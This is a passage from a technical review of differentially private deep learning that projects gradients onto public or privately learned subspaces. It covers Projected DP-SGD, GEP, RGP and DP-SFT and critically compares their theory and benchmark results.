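The analysis compares V with the leading directions for the population from which the examples come. The public second-moment matrix differs from the population's by an amount that shrinks as 1/√m. Standard bounds on this difference assume fresh examples at each step, but the algorithm reuses the same public examples, so the parameters come to depend on them. Zhou and colleagues therefore bound the difference for all the parameter values that a run could reach. Their bound includes a factor γ that measures the complexity of this set. This factor grows only like √(ln d) if the sorted gradient entries fall off at least as fast as 1/√j, where j is an entry's position in the order. Giving each of T steps its own public examples would avoid the dependence, but the error would then scale as √(T/m).

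A small error in the matrix can still rotate the subspace by a large angle if the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues are close together. Take k = 1 and a 2-by-2 matrix with 1.1 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its leading direction is the first axis. If sampling error adds 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries, the leading direction rotates by about 6 degrees. If the diagonal entries are instead 1.1 and 1.0, the same error rotates it by about 32 degrees.

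The earlier k/(Nε) bound for non-convex losses also has a term for errors in the subspace. In full, the bound on the average squared gradient has the order

k/(Nε) + Λ · γ² · ln d / m,

where Λ is the average of 1/gap² over the run. The gap is the difference between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues. The result assumes that the part of the gradient outside the leading subspace is at most a constant times the part inside.

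The second term comes from using public data, and neither more private data nor a larger ε reduces it. If the gap stays constant during training, a fixed number of public examples is enough. If the gap shrinks as t^(−1/4) with the step number t, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the number of public examples, m, has to be of order Nε. For N = 10,000 and ε = 0.42, that would be about 4,200 examples, ignoring constants.

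The dependence on the gap is probably pessimistic. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, confusing their directions loses little per-sample energy because both hold about the same amount. In the example with eigenvalues 1.1 and 1.0, the 32-degree turn lowers the captured share of the energy only from 52.4% to 51.1%. The average gradient can lose more, since it may lie mostly along one of the two directions.

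*Fast Dimension Independent Private AdaGrad on Publicly Estimated Subspaces* (Kairouz, Ribero and colleagues, 2020) combines a public subspace with AdaGrad, an optimizer that takes longer steps in directions where past gradients were small. Its analysis assumes convex losses whose gradients stay in one subspace of constant rank throughout training. The excess training loss is then of order 1/(Nε), with no factor of d, plus a term for the mismatch between the public subspace and the true one. If the gradients also shrink fast enough during the run, the algorithm needs on the order of Nε steps instead of N²ε². However, it requires a bound on the gradient norm at each step, set in advance, and the paper leaves open how to compute that bound privately.

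Another theorem in the same paper weakens the case for public data in this setting. In the earlier result for generalized linear models, plain DP-SGD's error depends on the rank r instead of d. The theorem extends this to other convex losses with unconstrained parameters. For constant r, the errors with and without the public subspace have the same order, so the subspace mainly reduces the number of training steps.

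### Gains only under strong privacy

Zhou and colleagues tested Projected DP-SGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using 10,000 private images and 100 public images from each dataset. The convolutional network had about 25,000 parameters. With k = 50 for MNIST and k = 70 for Fashion-MNIST, the projection kept 0.2% to 0.3% of the noise energy.

Even so, it was more accurate than DP-SGD only at ε ≤ 0.42 on MNIST and ε ≤ 0.72 on Fashion-MNIST, and less accurate at weaker privacy. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the discarded part of the gradient, which does not shrink when the noise does. The one-step conditions suggest the same pattern, because a larger ε lowers R and the subspace then needs to capture more energy. The crossover also appeared with 20,000 private images from MNIST and 50,000 from Fashion-MNIST.

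The learning rates partly explain the gains. Zhou and colleagues chose them separately for each method, and where projection helped on MNIST, the best rate with projection was two to four times that of DP-SGD. This agrees with the earlier calculation that projection helps mainly by allowing longer steps. On Fashion-MNIST, however, DP-SGD's best rate at the three strongest privacy levels was 0.01, the smallest value in the search. A lower rate might have improved DP-SGD there and narrowed the gap.

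The projected Fashion-MNIST runs also used ordinary DP-SGD for the first half of training, because accuracy was higher when projection began at epoch 15 of 30. The MNIST runs at ε ≥ 0.53 began projection equally late but did not beat DP-SGD.

Another arm of the experiment replaced the public subspace with a random Gaussian matrix with k = 800. This did not improve on DP-SGD at most privacy levels, although the matrix had at least eleven times as many dimensions as the public subspace. A random subspace of that size captures only about 3% of the gradient's energy, so the public images evidently supply useful information about the gradient's direction.

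Zhou and colleagues also varied the settings on MNIST at ε = 0.23. They tried k = 10, 20, 30 and 50. Accuracy was highest with k = 50, and training was slowest with k = 10. Accuracy rose as the number of public images increased from 50 to 150, but 100 images gave about the same accuracy as 150. Computing the eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, which can be reduced by recomputing the subspace every 10 or 20 steps instead of at every step. This lowered accuracy slightly, but it remained higher than with DP-SGD.

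### Gradient Embedding Perturbation

Yu and colleagues' method, Gradient Embedding Perturbation (GEP), uses the same kind of public subspace but keeps the residual gradient. It treats each private gradient's projection onto the subspace and its residual separately.

1. Split the gradient into its embedding Vᵀg, which has k entries, and its residual g − VVᵀg, which has d entries.
2. Clip the embedding to length S₁ and the residual to length S₂.
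3. Sum the embeddings and the residuals over the batch, and add noise to each sum.
4. Multiply the noisy embedding sum by V, add the noisy residual sum, and divide by the batch size B.

Each record now affects two noisy sums. Dividing embeddings by S₁ and residuals by S₂ gives two vectors of length at most 1. Placed end to end, they form a vector of length at most √2, so the sensitivity of the pair is √2. To match the guarantee of DP-SGD with noise multiplier σ, each rescaled coordinate needs noise with standard deviation √2·σ. After undoing the rescaling, the expected squared length of the noise is

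2σ²(k·S₁² + d·S₂²)/B².

For DP-SGD with clipping norm C = S₁, it is dσ²S₁²/B². The ratio of the two is

2(ρ + (S₂/S₁)²).

The residual noise still covers all d dimensions, so the ratio cannot fall below 2(S₂/S₁)² however small the subspace is. GEP reduces the noise only if the residuals are short enough to allow a small S₂. If S₂ is more than about 0.7 times S₁, GEP adds more noise than DP-SGD.

Yu and colleagues set S₁ = 10 and S₂ = 2. For ResNet20, which has about 270,000 parameters, the ratio is about 0.095 when k = 2,000. GEP's noise vector is therefore 31% as long as DP-SGD's, and 84% of its energy comes from the residual. Discarding the residual would also remove the factor of 2, reducing the ratio to ρ, or 0.0074. With the same settings, a model with a hundred times as many parameters would have a ratio of 0.08, and GEP's noise vector would be almost ten times as long as it is for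 ResNet20.

Their error bound for convex losses has the same form, of order (√k + r̄·√d)/(Nε), omitting a factor that depends on δ. Here r̄ is the average over steps of the squared length of the longest residual. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the longest residual is hard to bound, so the theorem does not establish an improvement over DP-SGD.

In the experiments, the subspace came from 2,000 ImageNet photographs, shrunk to the size of the private images and given random labels. Random labels can work because the label often affects a gradient's length more than its direction. In least-squares regression, for instance, each gradient is a multiple of the example's features, and the label changes only the multiplier. The table gives test accuracy for a small convolutional network on MNIST and for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

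| Private data | ε | DP-SGD | PATE | GEP without residual | GEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | 8 | 97.2% | 98.6% | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| SVHN | 2 | 87.1% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 92.3% |
| SVHN | 8 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 43.6% | 34.2% | 50.3% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 63.0% | 74.9% |

PATE trains many teacher models on separate parts of the private data and uses their noisy votes to label public examples for a student model. It was best on MNIST and worst on CIFAR-10, where each teacher has too little data to learn well. Its ε values depend on the private data, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

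At ε = 8, GEP came within a point of the non-private accuracy of 95.9% on SVHN, but fell 15.5 points short of the 90.4% on CIFAR-10. Its lead over DP-SGD may partly reflect the learning rate. Yu and colleagues describe a single initial rate of 0.1, but DP-SGD had about ten times the noise energy and would normally need a lower rate. The DP-SGD baseline was also weak by later standards. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) lists results of 81.4% and 82.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without projection or pre-training.

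This objection applies less to the comparison between GEP and its version without the residual, since that version has even less noise. Keeping the residual added 11.9 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. On MNIST, GEP beat DP-SGD, but the version without the residual did worse than DP-SGD.

### A biased update or a noisier one

Yu and colleagues object that discarding the residual, as Zhou and colleagues do, leaves a systematic error that neither a larger privacy budget nor more private data can remove. Zhou and colleagues reply that adding noise in the full space makes GEP's error depend on d again. They add that GEP's analysis avoids this dependence only by using fresh public examples at every step, so the public dataset would have to grow with the number of steps.

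Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows when each objection matters. They trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on features from a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images. The classifier had 40,960 parameters, k was 200, and they used 500 CIFAR-10 test images as public data.

| ε | DP-SGD | GEP without residual | GEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
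| 1 | 93.2% | 93.1% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.8% |

At ε = 0.1, the residual was so noisy that keeping it made no difference. From ε = 1 upwards, the biased method, which discards the residual, did slightly worse than DP-SGD without projection, while GEP still did better than DP-SGD. The biased method therefore loses its advantage over DP-SGD between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, close to where Projected DP-SGD lost its advantage on the digit and clothing images.

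On ResNet20, the biased method beat DP-SGD even at ε = 8. The network has about eleven times as many parameters as the one Zhou and colleagues used, so DP-SGD adds more noise for the projection to remove. A subspace of up to 2,000 dimensions also loses less of the gradient than one of 50 or 70.

The size of GEP's advantage on ResNet20 is harder to explain. The earlier equal-curvature calculation extends to GEP if clipping does not shorten the residuals. Progress per step is then 1/(1 + 0.095R) of a noiseless step, compared with α²/(α + 0.0074R) when the algorithm discards the residual. With α = 0.88, roughly the lowest value that Yu and colleagues measured, GEP makes more progress only if R is below about 1.6. Standard accounting for the run at ε = 8 suggests σ ≈ 1.4, so R would be that low only if the average clipped gradient were more than half as long as the clipping norm. This is unlikely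 because gradients of different examples partly cancel. Discarding the residual should therefore probably give more progress per step, but in the experiment it lowered accuracy by almost 12 points.

Unequal curvature could explain the discrepancy. Much of the remaining progress can come from small gradient components in flat directions, where noise does little harm in the short run. An algorithm that always discards the residual may also leave errors in the same directions uncorrected, so α could fall during its run even if it stays high when the residual is kept. Both effects favour an update that includes every direction, even if it is noisy.

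GEP is not strictly unbiased either, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because clipping changes the average gradient. The subspace usually captures less of a single gradient than of the batch average, so many individual residuals may be longer than the clipping threshold S₂. Clipping would then shrink the residual part of the update but not remove it.

### When public and private data differ

For natural images, GEP was not sensitive to the choice of public data. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, Yu and colleagues obtained 74.8% accuracy with ImageNet images, 74.7% with images from CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with different classes) and 75.1% with randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images gave the lowest accuracy, 72.9%. They suggest that the model overfits correctly labelled public images, whose gradients then contain less information about the private gradients. Doubling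 the number of ImageNet images to 4,000 raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, propose a way to compare candidate datasets before training. They take a batch of private and a batch of public examples, give both random labels, and compute all the per-sample gradients at the model's initial parameters. A singular value decomposition then gives the k leading directions of each batch, with k = 16 in their experiments. The distance between the two subspaces is

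√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k),

where θ₁, …, θ_k are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any in the other, and each later angle is the smallest among directions at right angles to those already matched. Two planes in a room that share a line and tilt 30 degrees apart have principal angles of 0 and 30 degrees, so their distance is 0.5. (For k = 16 the formula can reach 4, but all the published values lie below 1, so Gu and colleagues probably rescaled them.)

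They ran GEP at ε = 2 with several public datasets for each private one. Where the public and private datasets have the same name, the public images came from that dataset's test set. The chest X-ray scores are areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing gives 50%, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Private data | Public data | Distance | GEP | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.20 | 58.6% | 52.2% |
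| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.24 | 57.6% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.28 | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| SVHN | SVHN | 0.25 | 91.3% | 83.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.31 | 89.3% | 83.2% |
| SVHN | Digits on photographs | 0.39 | 89.1% | 83.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.34 | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flowers | 0.43 | 84.5% | 79.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.50 | 83.9% | 79.8% |
| Chest X-rays | Same X-ray dataset | 0.15 | 69.0% | 64.9% |
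| Chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 0.36 | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| Chest X-rays | CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 48.8% | 64.9% |

For all four private datasets, a smaller distance went with a higher score. The distance ranked CIFAR-100 ahead of CIFAR-10 itself as public data for CIFAR-10. Task2Vec, an older measure of dataset similarity, put CIFAR-100 and the children's X-rays equally far from the private X-rays, although CIFAR-100 left the model no better than guessing and the children's X-rays improved it.

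The distance ranks candidate public datasets but does not show whether any of them will help. Handwritten digits, at a distance of 0.50, improved the Fashion-MNIST model by four points, while CIFAR-100, at 0.55, made the X-ray model sixteen points worse.

That loss is larger than a poor subspace should cause. The X-ray experiment trained only the last layer of a pre-trained network, about 28,000 parameters, with k = 100, S₁ = 3 and S₂ = 1. If the public subspace captured nothing, the whole gradient would be residual. GEP's noise-to-signal ratio would then be about twice DP-SGD's, provided that gradients were longer than the clipping norms. Doubling R has the same effect as raising σ by 41%, which would not normally reduce a model from 64.9% to chance. The learning rate or the clipping norms may have been unsuitable for gradients that lay mostly outside the subspace.

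Gu and colleagues also prove that GEP's excess loss grows with the distance. Their bound on the residuals is proportional to the largest singular value of the private gradient matrix, which grows with the number of examples. For 2,000 gradients of length 1 with a stable rank of 10, that value is about 14. Even a distance of 0.15 then gives a bound of about 3, although no residual can be longer than 1. The evidence for the measure is therefore mainly empirical.

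Computing the distance once seems to be enough, because the order of the candidates hardly changed while a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. Rankings computed with a small network of about 30,000 parameters usually matched those from larger models. The basic calculation uses private gradients without noise, so choosing a dataset with it leaks some information. Gu and colleagues consider this leak comparable to that from ordinary hyperparameter tuning. They also give a private version, but its accuracy guarantee covers only k = 1 and requires a number of private examples proportional to d.

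### A test on human poses

In *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation*, Sivangi, Henderson and Deligianni (2025) applied Projected DP-SGD outside classification, to a model that locates joints such as elbows and knees in photographs. They took a small vision transformer pre-trained on a public pose dataset and fine-tuned it on MPII, which contains about 40,000 annotated people. They computed the 50-dimensional public subspace from 100 MPII images that they had set aside. The score is the percentage of joints placed within half a head length of the correct position.

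When they fine-tuned only the later layers with a clipping norm of 0.01, projection raised the score from 63.9% to 78.5% at ε = 0.2 and from 78.2% to 80.6% at ε = 0.8. The same fine-tuning without privacy gave 89.4%. The gain was largest under the strongest privacy, as in the image classification experiments. When they fine-tuned all the layers with a clipping norm of 0.1, projection was slightly worse than DP-SGD.

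The DP-SGD baseline depended heavily on the clipping norm C. At ε = 0.2, raising C from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1 lowered its score from 63.9% to 28.5% and then to 5.9%. Sivangi and colleagues attribute this to the larger noise. But raising C can also act like raising the learning rate, so the drop suggests that the learning rate was too high for DP-SGD. Even the smallest norm they tried may have been too large. Some of the 14.6-point gain at ε = 0.2 could therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline.

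Projection showed no clear benefit on a second dataset, HumanART, which includes paintings and sculptures. DP-SGD reached an average precision of 40.7 at ε = 0.4, while the best highlighted result for projection was 38.7, at the weaker privacy of ε = 0.8.

### Whether suitable public data exist, and how best to use them

Public data are scarce in some of the fields that most need privacy. The ImageNet results suggest that public images don't have to match the private ones closely for everyday photographs, but the X-ray experiment shows that unrelated public images can work very poorly for medical data. Synthetic images could be a substitute. For dataset condensation, Zheng and colleagues use a generative model to produce images that resemble the private ones, then compute the subspace from those. But a generator trained on few medical images may not produce useful substitutes for them.

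Where good public data exist, one could train on them directly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a large public dataset might make the private data unnecessary. Partly for this reason, they use only about 100 public images, which they describe as too few to train an accurate model. However, none of the three methods they compare uses the public images for anything other than computing the subspace, such as training on them first.

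In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 2, a ResNet20 trained from scratch with GEP reached 59.7% accuracy using ImageNet images for its subspace. Plain DP-SGD reached 93.4% when it trained only a linear classifier on features learned from ImageNet, and adding GEP raised this to 94.8%. The comparison is uneven because pre-training used far more images than the 2,000 used for the subspace. But anyone with access to the full collection can pre-train on it, and projection then adds little.

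In the pose experiments, Sivangi and colleagues also treated blurred copies of the private photographs as public and used their gradients without noise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the blurred images alone scored 83.6%. Their best private method, which combined noise-free gradients from the blurred images with projection, scored about 82.6%. The private training would have been unnecessary if the blurred images really were public, and otherwise the formal guarantee would not cover whatever the blurring failed to hide.

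The comparison is closer when the public dataset is small and comes from a relevant field. Gu and colleagues continued pre-training existing networks on a few public images before fine-tuning them privately. On skin-lesion photographs, 300 public images raised one network's score from 85.4% to 87.1% and a vision transformer's from 73.7% to 84.9%. Unrelated public images lowered the first network's score by only about half a point, so this approach carried less risk than projection did on X-rays. With 2,000 public chest X-rays, continued pre-training improved three networks by only 0.1 to 2.1 points. GEP gained 4.1 points from public X-rays of the same kind, and it reached a higher final score on the architecture that both approaches used, 69.0% against 67.5%.

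## Subspaces learned from the private run under the privacy budget

Without suitable public data, an algorithm has to find its subspace in the private gradients, which uses part of the privacy budget. In the worst case, the number of records this requires grows with √d, so the dependence on dimension that projection removes from the training noise reappears in the search for the subspace. Reparametrized Gradient Perturbation, DP-SFT and TP-TopK try to use less of the budget by searching only in outputs that training has already made private.

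### The cost of a private search

The most direct approach is to publish a noisy version of the second-moment matrix and compute its leading eigenvectors. *Analyze Gauss* (Dwork, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) studies this for N records, each a vector x of length at most 1, such as a clipped per-sample gradient divided by the clipping norm. One record adds xxᵀ to the matrix, and the squared entries of xxᵀ sum to at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and the Gaussian mechanism applies. Computing the eigenvectors from the noisy matrix is post-processing, which uses no additional privacy budget.

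A symmetric matrix of pure noise also has leading eigenvectors, which can be mistaken for real gradient directions. If each entry has standard deviation 4.84, the classical value for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the largest eigenvalue of the noise is about 2 × 4.84 × √d, or about 9,700 for a million parameters. The total energy of the N records is at most N, so a real direction with a tenth of that energy matches the noise only when N is at least about 97,000. The matrix would also have 10¹² entries and take up about four terabytes.

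Dwork and colleagues prove that this subspace captures at most order k√d less energy than the best one, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε. They also prove that no private algorithm can do much better on every dataset. Their hard datasets come from fingerprinting codes, which were designed to trace people who leak copies of a file. Tsfadia (2024) restates the result in *On Differentially Private Subspace Estimation in a Distribution-Free Setting* as a lower bound on N: an algorithm with ε = 1 that always comes within 0.1% of the best subspace's energy needs N of at least order k√d.

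When the gap between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues is large, the error in the subspace is of order √d divided by the gap. For data from a fixed distribution, the gap grows with N, so the error shrinks. But Tsfadia points out that the gap cannot exceed N/k, even for data that lie exactly in a k-dimensional subspace, so N must still grow with √d to keep the error small.

Singhal and Steinke (2021), in *Privately Learning Subspaces*, trace the problem to noise addition itself. Suppose all N records are the same random vector, with entries of ±1/√d. The data have rank 1, but describing their direction takes about d bits. Under concentrated differential privacy, the variant that the Gaussian mechanism satisfies, the output can carry at most on the order of N² bits about the data, so N must be at least on the order of √d.

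A short calculation, not taken from these papers, shows the same cost for a direction learned from DP-SGD's noisy gradients. Suppose that the average clipped gradient G stays the same for T steps. Summing the noisy gradients multiplies the signal's length by T and the noise's length by √T, so the noise-to-signal ratio falls from R to R/T. The direction of the sum then captures a share

α ≈ 1/(1 + R/T)

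of the gradient's energy. With the million-parameter example's R of 25, 25 steps give α = 0.5. In terms of the privacy parameter μ, reaching α = 0.5 takes about √d · C/(μ‖G‖) records if σ is well above 1. For μ = 0.5 and a gradient a fifth as long as C, that is 10,000 records. The cost is therefore real but affordable for a large dataset, provided that the gradient keeps its direction for long enough.

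### Data that lie almost exactly in a subspace

Some algorithms avoid the √d, but only for very regular data. In the exact case of Singhal and Steinke, all but a few records lie in one k-dimensional subspace, and no smaller subspace contains many of them. The algorithm scores each candidate subspace by the number of records it contains minus the largest number in any strictly smaller subspace. The correct subspace scores far higher than every other, and one record changes a score only slightly, so the algorithm can select the correct subspace privately. It needs about k + log(1/δ)/ε records, regardless of d. Checking the candidates takes too long in practice, but *Private and polynomial time algorithms for learning Gaussians and beyond* (2021) gives an efficient algorithm under somewhat different assumptions.

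The exact method fails if every record moves slightly off the subspace. For that case, Singhal and Steinke use a different procedure:

1. Split the records into groups of about k.
2. Compute each group's leading subspace without noise.
3. Project the same random reference points onto every group's subspace.
4. Divide the space of possible answers into cells, and use a private histogram to find a cell that most groups agree on.
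5. Compute the final subspace from a point in that cell.

One record affects only one group, and the histogram reveals a cell only if many groups fall into it. The groups agree this closely only if the (k+1)th eigenvalue of the data's covariance is smaller than the kth by a factor that grows polynomially with d.

Tsfadia weakens this requirement and measures it on the dataset itself. Let aⱼ be the jth singular value of the matrix whose rows are the records. For small k, finding a nearly optimal subspace with a number of records independent of d is possible if and only if a_{k+1}/a_k is at most about 1/√d. The practical version of the algorithm outperformed noise addition on high-dimensional points very close to a subspace.

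Real gradients are far from meeting this condition. In the language-model experiment of Li and colleagues, the kth singular value of the average gradients for seven million parameters fell roughly as k^(−0.6). The 101st was therefore about 0.994 times the 100th, while the condition would require a ratio of about 0.0004. Tsfadia doubts that typical training meets the condition and suggests that, if training cannot be changed to meet it, private subspace estimation may be the wrong way to improve DP-SGD.

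That conclusion is stronger than the bounds alone support. The bounds apply to the hardest datasets with a given gap, and to algorithms that must come close to the best subspace. Projection can help even with a much worse subspace, as long as it captures sufficiently more energy than a random one would.

### Reparametrized Gradient Perturbation

In *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization*, Yu and colleagues derive directions separately for each weight matrix from the updates that training has already made. Their method, Reparametrized Gradient Perturbation (RGP), writes a weight matrix W as LR + W̃, where L is a tall matrix with r columns, R is a wide matrix with r rows, and W̃ = W − LR is the remainder. The network's outputs stay the same, but backpropagation now computes gradients only for L and R.

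1. Subtract the initial weights from the current ones to get the total update so far, Δ.
2. Multiply a random R by Δ to get L, multiply L by Δ to get a new R, and make the columns of L and the rows of R orthonormal. This is one round of power iteration, a cheap way to approximate the leading directions.
3. Compute each example's gradients for L and R, which are GRᵀ and LᵀG if G is the example's gradient for W.
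4. Clip these gradients together to length C, sum them over the batch, and add noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.
5. Combine the noisy sums ∂L and ∂R into an update for the whole matrix, (∂L)R + L(∂R) − LLᵀ(∂L)R.

Without noise, the last expression is the projection of G onto the matrices whose columns lie in the span of L or whose rows lie in the span of R. For a 768-by-768 matrix with r = 8, this is the reduction from 590,000 numbers to about 12,000 described earlier. The method also saves a lot of memory because it never has to store a full per-sample gradient.

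The accounting is the same as for DP-SGD. L and R depend only on the starting weights and earlier noisy outputs, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C, and finding them uses none of the privacy budget. During a warm-up period, before Δ is informative, the algorithm takes the directions from the weights. But the clipping is slightly wasteful, because the part of G that lies in both spans appears in both gradients and counts twice toward the clipped length, while step 5 uses only one of the two noisy copies. If most of the gradient lies in that part, this nearly doubles the noise-to-signal ratio.

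A signal is easier to find in noise if it is a low-rank matrix than if it can point in any direction. Suppose Δ is a rank-one signal plus independent noise with standard deviation s in each entry. For a 768-by-768 matrix, the noise has length 768s, but it is spread over hundreds of directions. A standard result about random matrices is that a singular value decomposition starts to detect the signal once its length exceeds about √768 · s, or 28s. Without the low-rank structure, the signal would have to be about as long as the noise to account for half of the total. RGP gets only part of this benefit because it uses a single round of power iteration from a random start, which is less sensitive than a full decomposition.

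The method also depends on directions staying useful from one step to the next. Yu and colleagues projected gradients onto the eight leading directions of the previous epoch's gradient, which lost little more than projecting onto the current gradient's leading directions. They used the same 500 examples both times and added no noise, so the test shows that the directions persist, but not that they can be found from noisy updates.

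The table gives accuracy at ε = 8. The image model is the wide residual network mentioned earlier, trained from scratch. The last column gives BERT's average accuracy on four language tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, detecting duplicate questions, matching answers to questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
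| DP-SGD | 91.6% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| RGP with random directions | 91.7% | 51.0% | 79.9% |
| DP-PowerSGD | 91.9% | 57.1% | – |
| RGP | 94.2% | 63.4% | 83.9% |
| Full training without privacy | 97.2% | 93.3% | 88.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain came from the learned directions, since random directions did worse than DP-SGD. The gain was 6.4 points at ε = 4 and similar under the stronger privacy of ε = 2, at 6.6 points. DP-PowerSGD also uses low-rank directions but adds noise to the full gradient before projecting, and it gained only 1.2 points over DP-SGD.

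On BERT, random directions accounted for 14.2 of the 18.2 points by which RGP beat DP-SGD. The DP-SGD baseline was also very weak. Training only BERT's final linear layer without privacy gave 64.2%, so DP-SGD gained almost nothing from updating 110 million parameters. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that DP-SGD performs better with larger batches and full numerical precision, but say RGP improves in that setup too. The four-point gap between learned and random directions is therefore more informative than the 18.2-point gap between RGP and DP-SGD.

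An attack that tries to identify training examples by their low loss did no better than guessing against RGP at ε = 8. On the sentence-inference task, low-rank training *without* noise reduced the attack's success from 60.3% to 52.3%, where 50% is chance. This suggests that restricting updates makes memorization harder, but a test with one simple attack cannot replace a privacy guarantee.

### Directions from one private epoch

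RGP searches for a subspace throughout training. DP-SFT, which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, instead does this in a separate first stage. It treats all parameters as one long vector.

1. Fine-tune all d parameters for one epoch with clipping and noise, and save the parameters at regular intervals.
2. Subtract the starting parameters from each saved copy, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix.
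3. Take the k leading directions of this matrix by singular value decomposition. These form the basis.
4. Continue fine-tuning from the end of the first stage. Project each per-sample gradient onto the basis, clip it, add noise in k dimensions and map the result back to the full space.

The algorithm saves about k copies and keeps k directions, so the decomposition discards almost nothing and the subspace is essentially the span of the saved differences.

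Both stages use the private data, so both count toward the privacy budget. Zheng and colleagues give a share p₁ of ε and δ to the first stage and the rest to the second. Adding the stages' budgets this way overstates the total privacy loss, as it did for the fourteen releases earlier. If each stage behaves like a single Gaussian release, stages with ε = 3 and ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ combine to ε ≈ 3.2 instead of 4.

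The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. The value of k was 64 for the sentence-inference task MNLI and 32 for the other tasks. IMDB consists of long film reviews, SST-2 of short ones, and QNLI of question-and-answer pairs. Two of the baselines train only small added components, either low-rank matrices (LoRA) or extra layers (adapters). All the private results below have a stated ε of 4.

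| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on all parameters | 75.9% | 78.9% | 60.0% | 33.5% |
| LoRA with DP-SGD | 88.8% | 88.9% | 80.5% | 43.3% |
| Adapters with DP-SGD | 89.1% | 87.5% | 80.6% | 75.7% |
| DP-SFT, main result | 93.2% | 93.5% | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| DP-SFT, noisy first stage | 78.9% | 86.0% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| Full fine-tuning without privacy | 95.1% | 94.2% | 92.5% | 87.8% |

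The main result looks almost as good as training without privacy, but its first stage appears to have run without noise. When the first stage was noisy, with ε = 3 for the search and ε = 1 for the second stage, accuracy fell by 7 to 51 points. Reducing the main version's stated budget from ε = 4 to ε = 1 barely changed its accuracy (93.3% on SST-2 and 86.5% on MNLI), which would be very surprising if the path had contained the noise that the smaller budget requires.

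A training path computed from the private data without noise has no differential privacy guarantee, for the same reason that a basis computed from raw private gradients has none. The second stage also starts from the first stage's model, so the final model could retain the effects of an epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. Therefore, only the row with the noisy first stage tests whether a subspace can be learned from the private run itself. That version beat DP-SGD applied to all parameters by two to seven points, but did worse than LoRA and adapters on every task.

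Zheng and colleagues argue that the search need not use the private data, because a subspace from a related public dataset works nearly as well. With a subspace from IMDB, private training on SST-2 reached 90.1% at ε = 4, and with a subspace from SST-2, it reached 90.9% on IMDB. These scores are one to two points above the best private baseline. However, both datasets contain film reviews labelled by sentiment, so this is an easy case of transfer. If the second stage again started from the first stage's model, that model would already have learned sentiment classification from the public reviews, and the scores would reflect ordinary pre-training as well as the subspace.

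### Low-dimensional paths made of noise

DP-SFT assumes that fine-tuning moves the parameters mainly along a few directions. Training paths often look low-dimensional, but a path made entirely of noise would look much the same.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long random walk with independent steps and far more dimensions than steps, the jth principal component explains a share 6/(π²j²) of the variance. The first component accounts for about 61%, and the first twelve for about 95%. The variance is concentrated in these few components even though no direction is special before the walk begins. This happens because each position contains all the earlier steps, so nearby positions are similar and the largest differences are between the early and late parts of the path.

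This result applies to positions measured from their average. DP-SFT measures them from the starting point, which strengthens the effect. By a similar calculation, the leading direction of a pure random walk then holds 8/π², or about 81%, of the energy.

Actual training also has a consistent drift, which tends to dominate the first component in a long run, while the later components still behave like those of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances for a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet without privacy noise resembled those of a random walk with drift.

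For DP-SFT, the formula α ≈ 1/(1 + R/T) gives an idea of how much signal the noisy path contains. Suppose that the first stage runs for 2,100 steps on batches of 32, roughly one epoch of SST-2, with σ = 0.5. With 125 million parameters, R is at least 30,000, even if the average gradient is as long as the clipping norm. The path then captures at most about 6.5% of the gradient's energy. If the average gradient is a tenth as long as the clipping norm, the share is about 0.07%. (The formula assumes plain gradient steps, while DP-SFT uses Adam.)

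Both shares are thousands of times larger than the share a random 32-dimensional subspace would capture. The noisy path can therefore contain useful information even though almost all of its length is noise, which fits the modest improvement over DP-SGD. But one cannot tell from the path's singular values how much signal it contains, so one has to measure how much of a noiseless gradient the subspace captures.

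### Choosing parameters after a private warm-up

Zhang measures this for TP-TopK, which selects individual parameters instead of directions that mix them. Parameters selected by a private warm-up held substantially more gradient energy than random selections of the same size, even at ε = 1.

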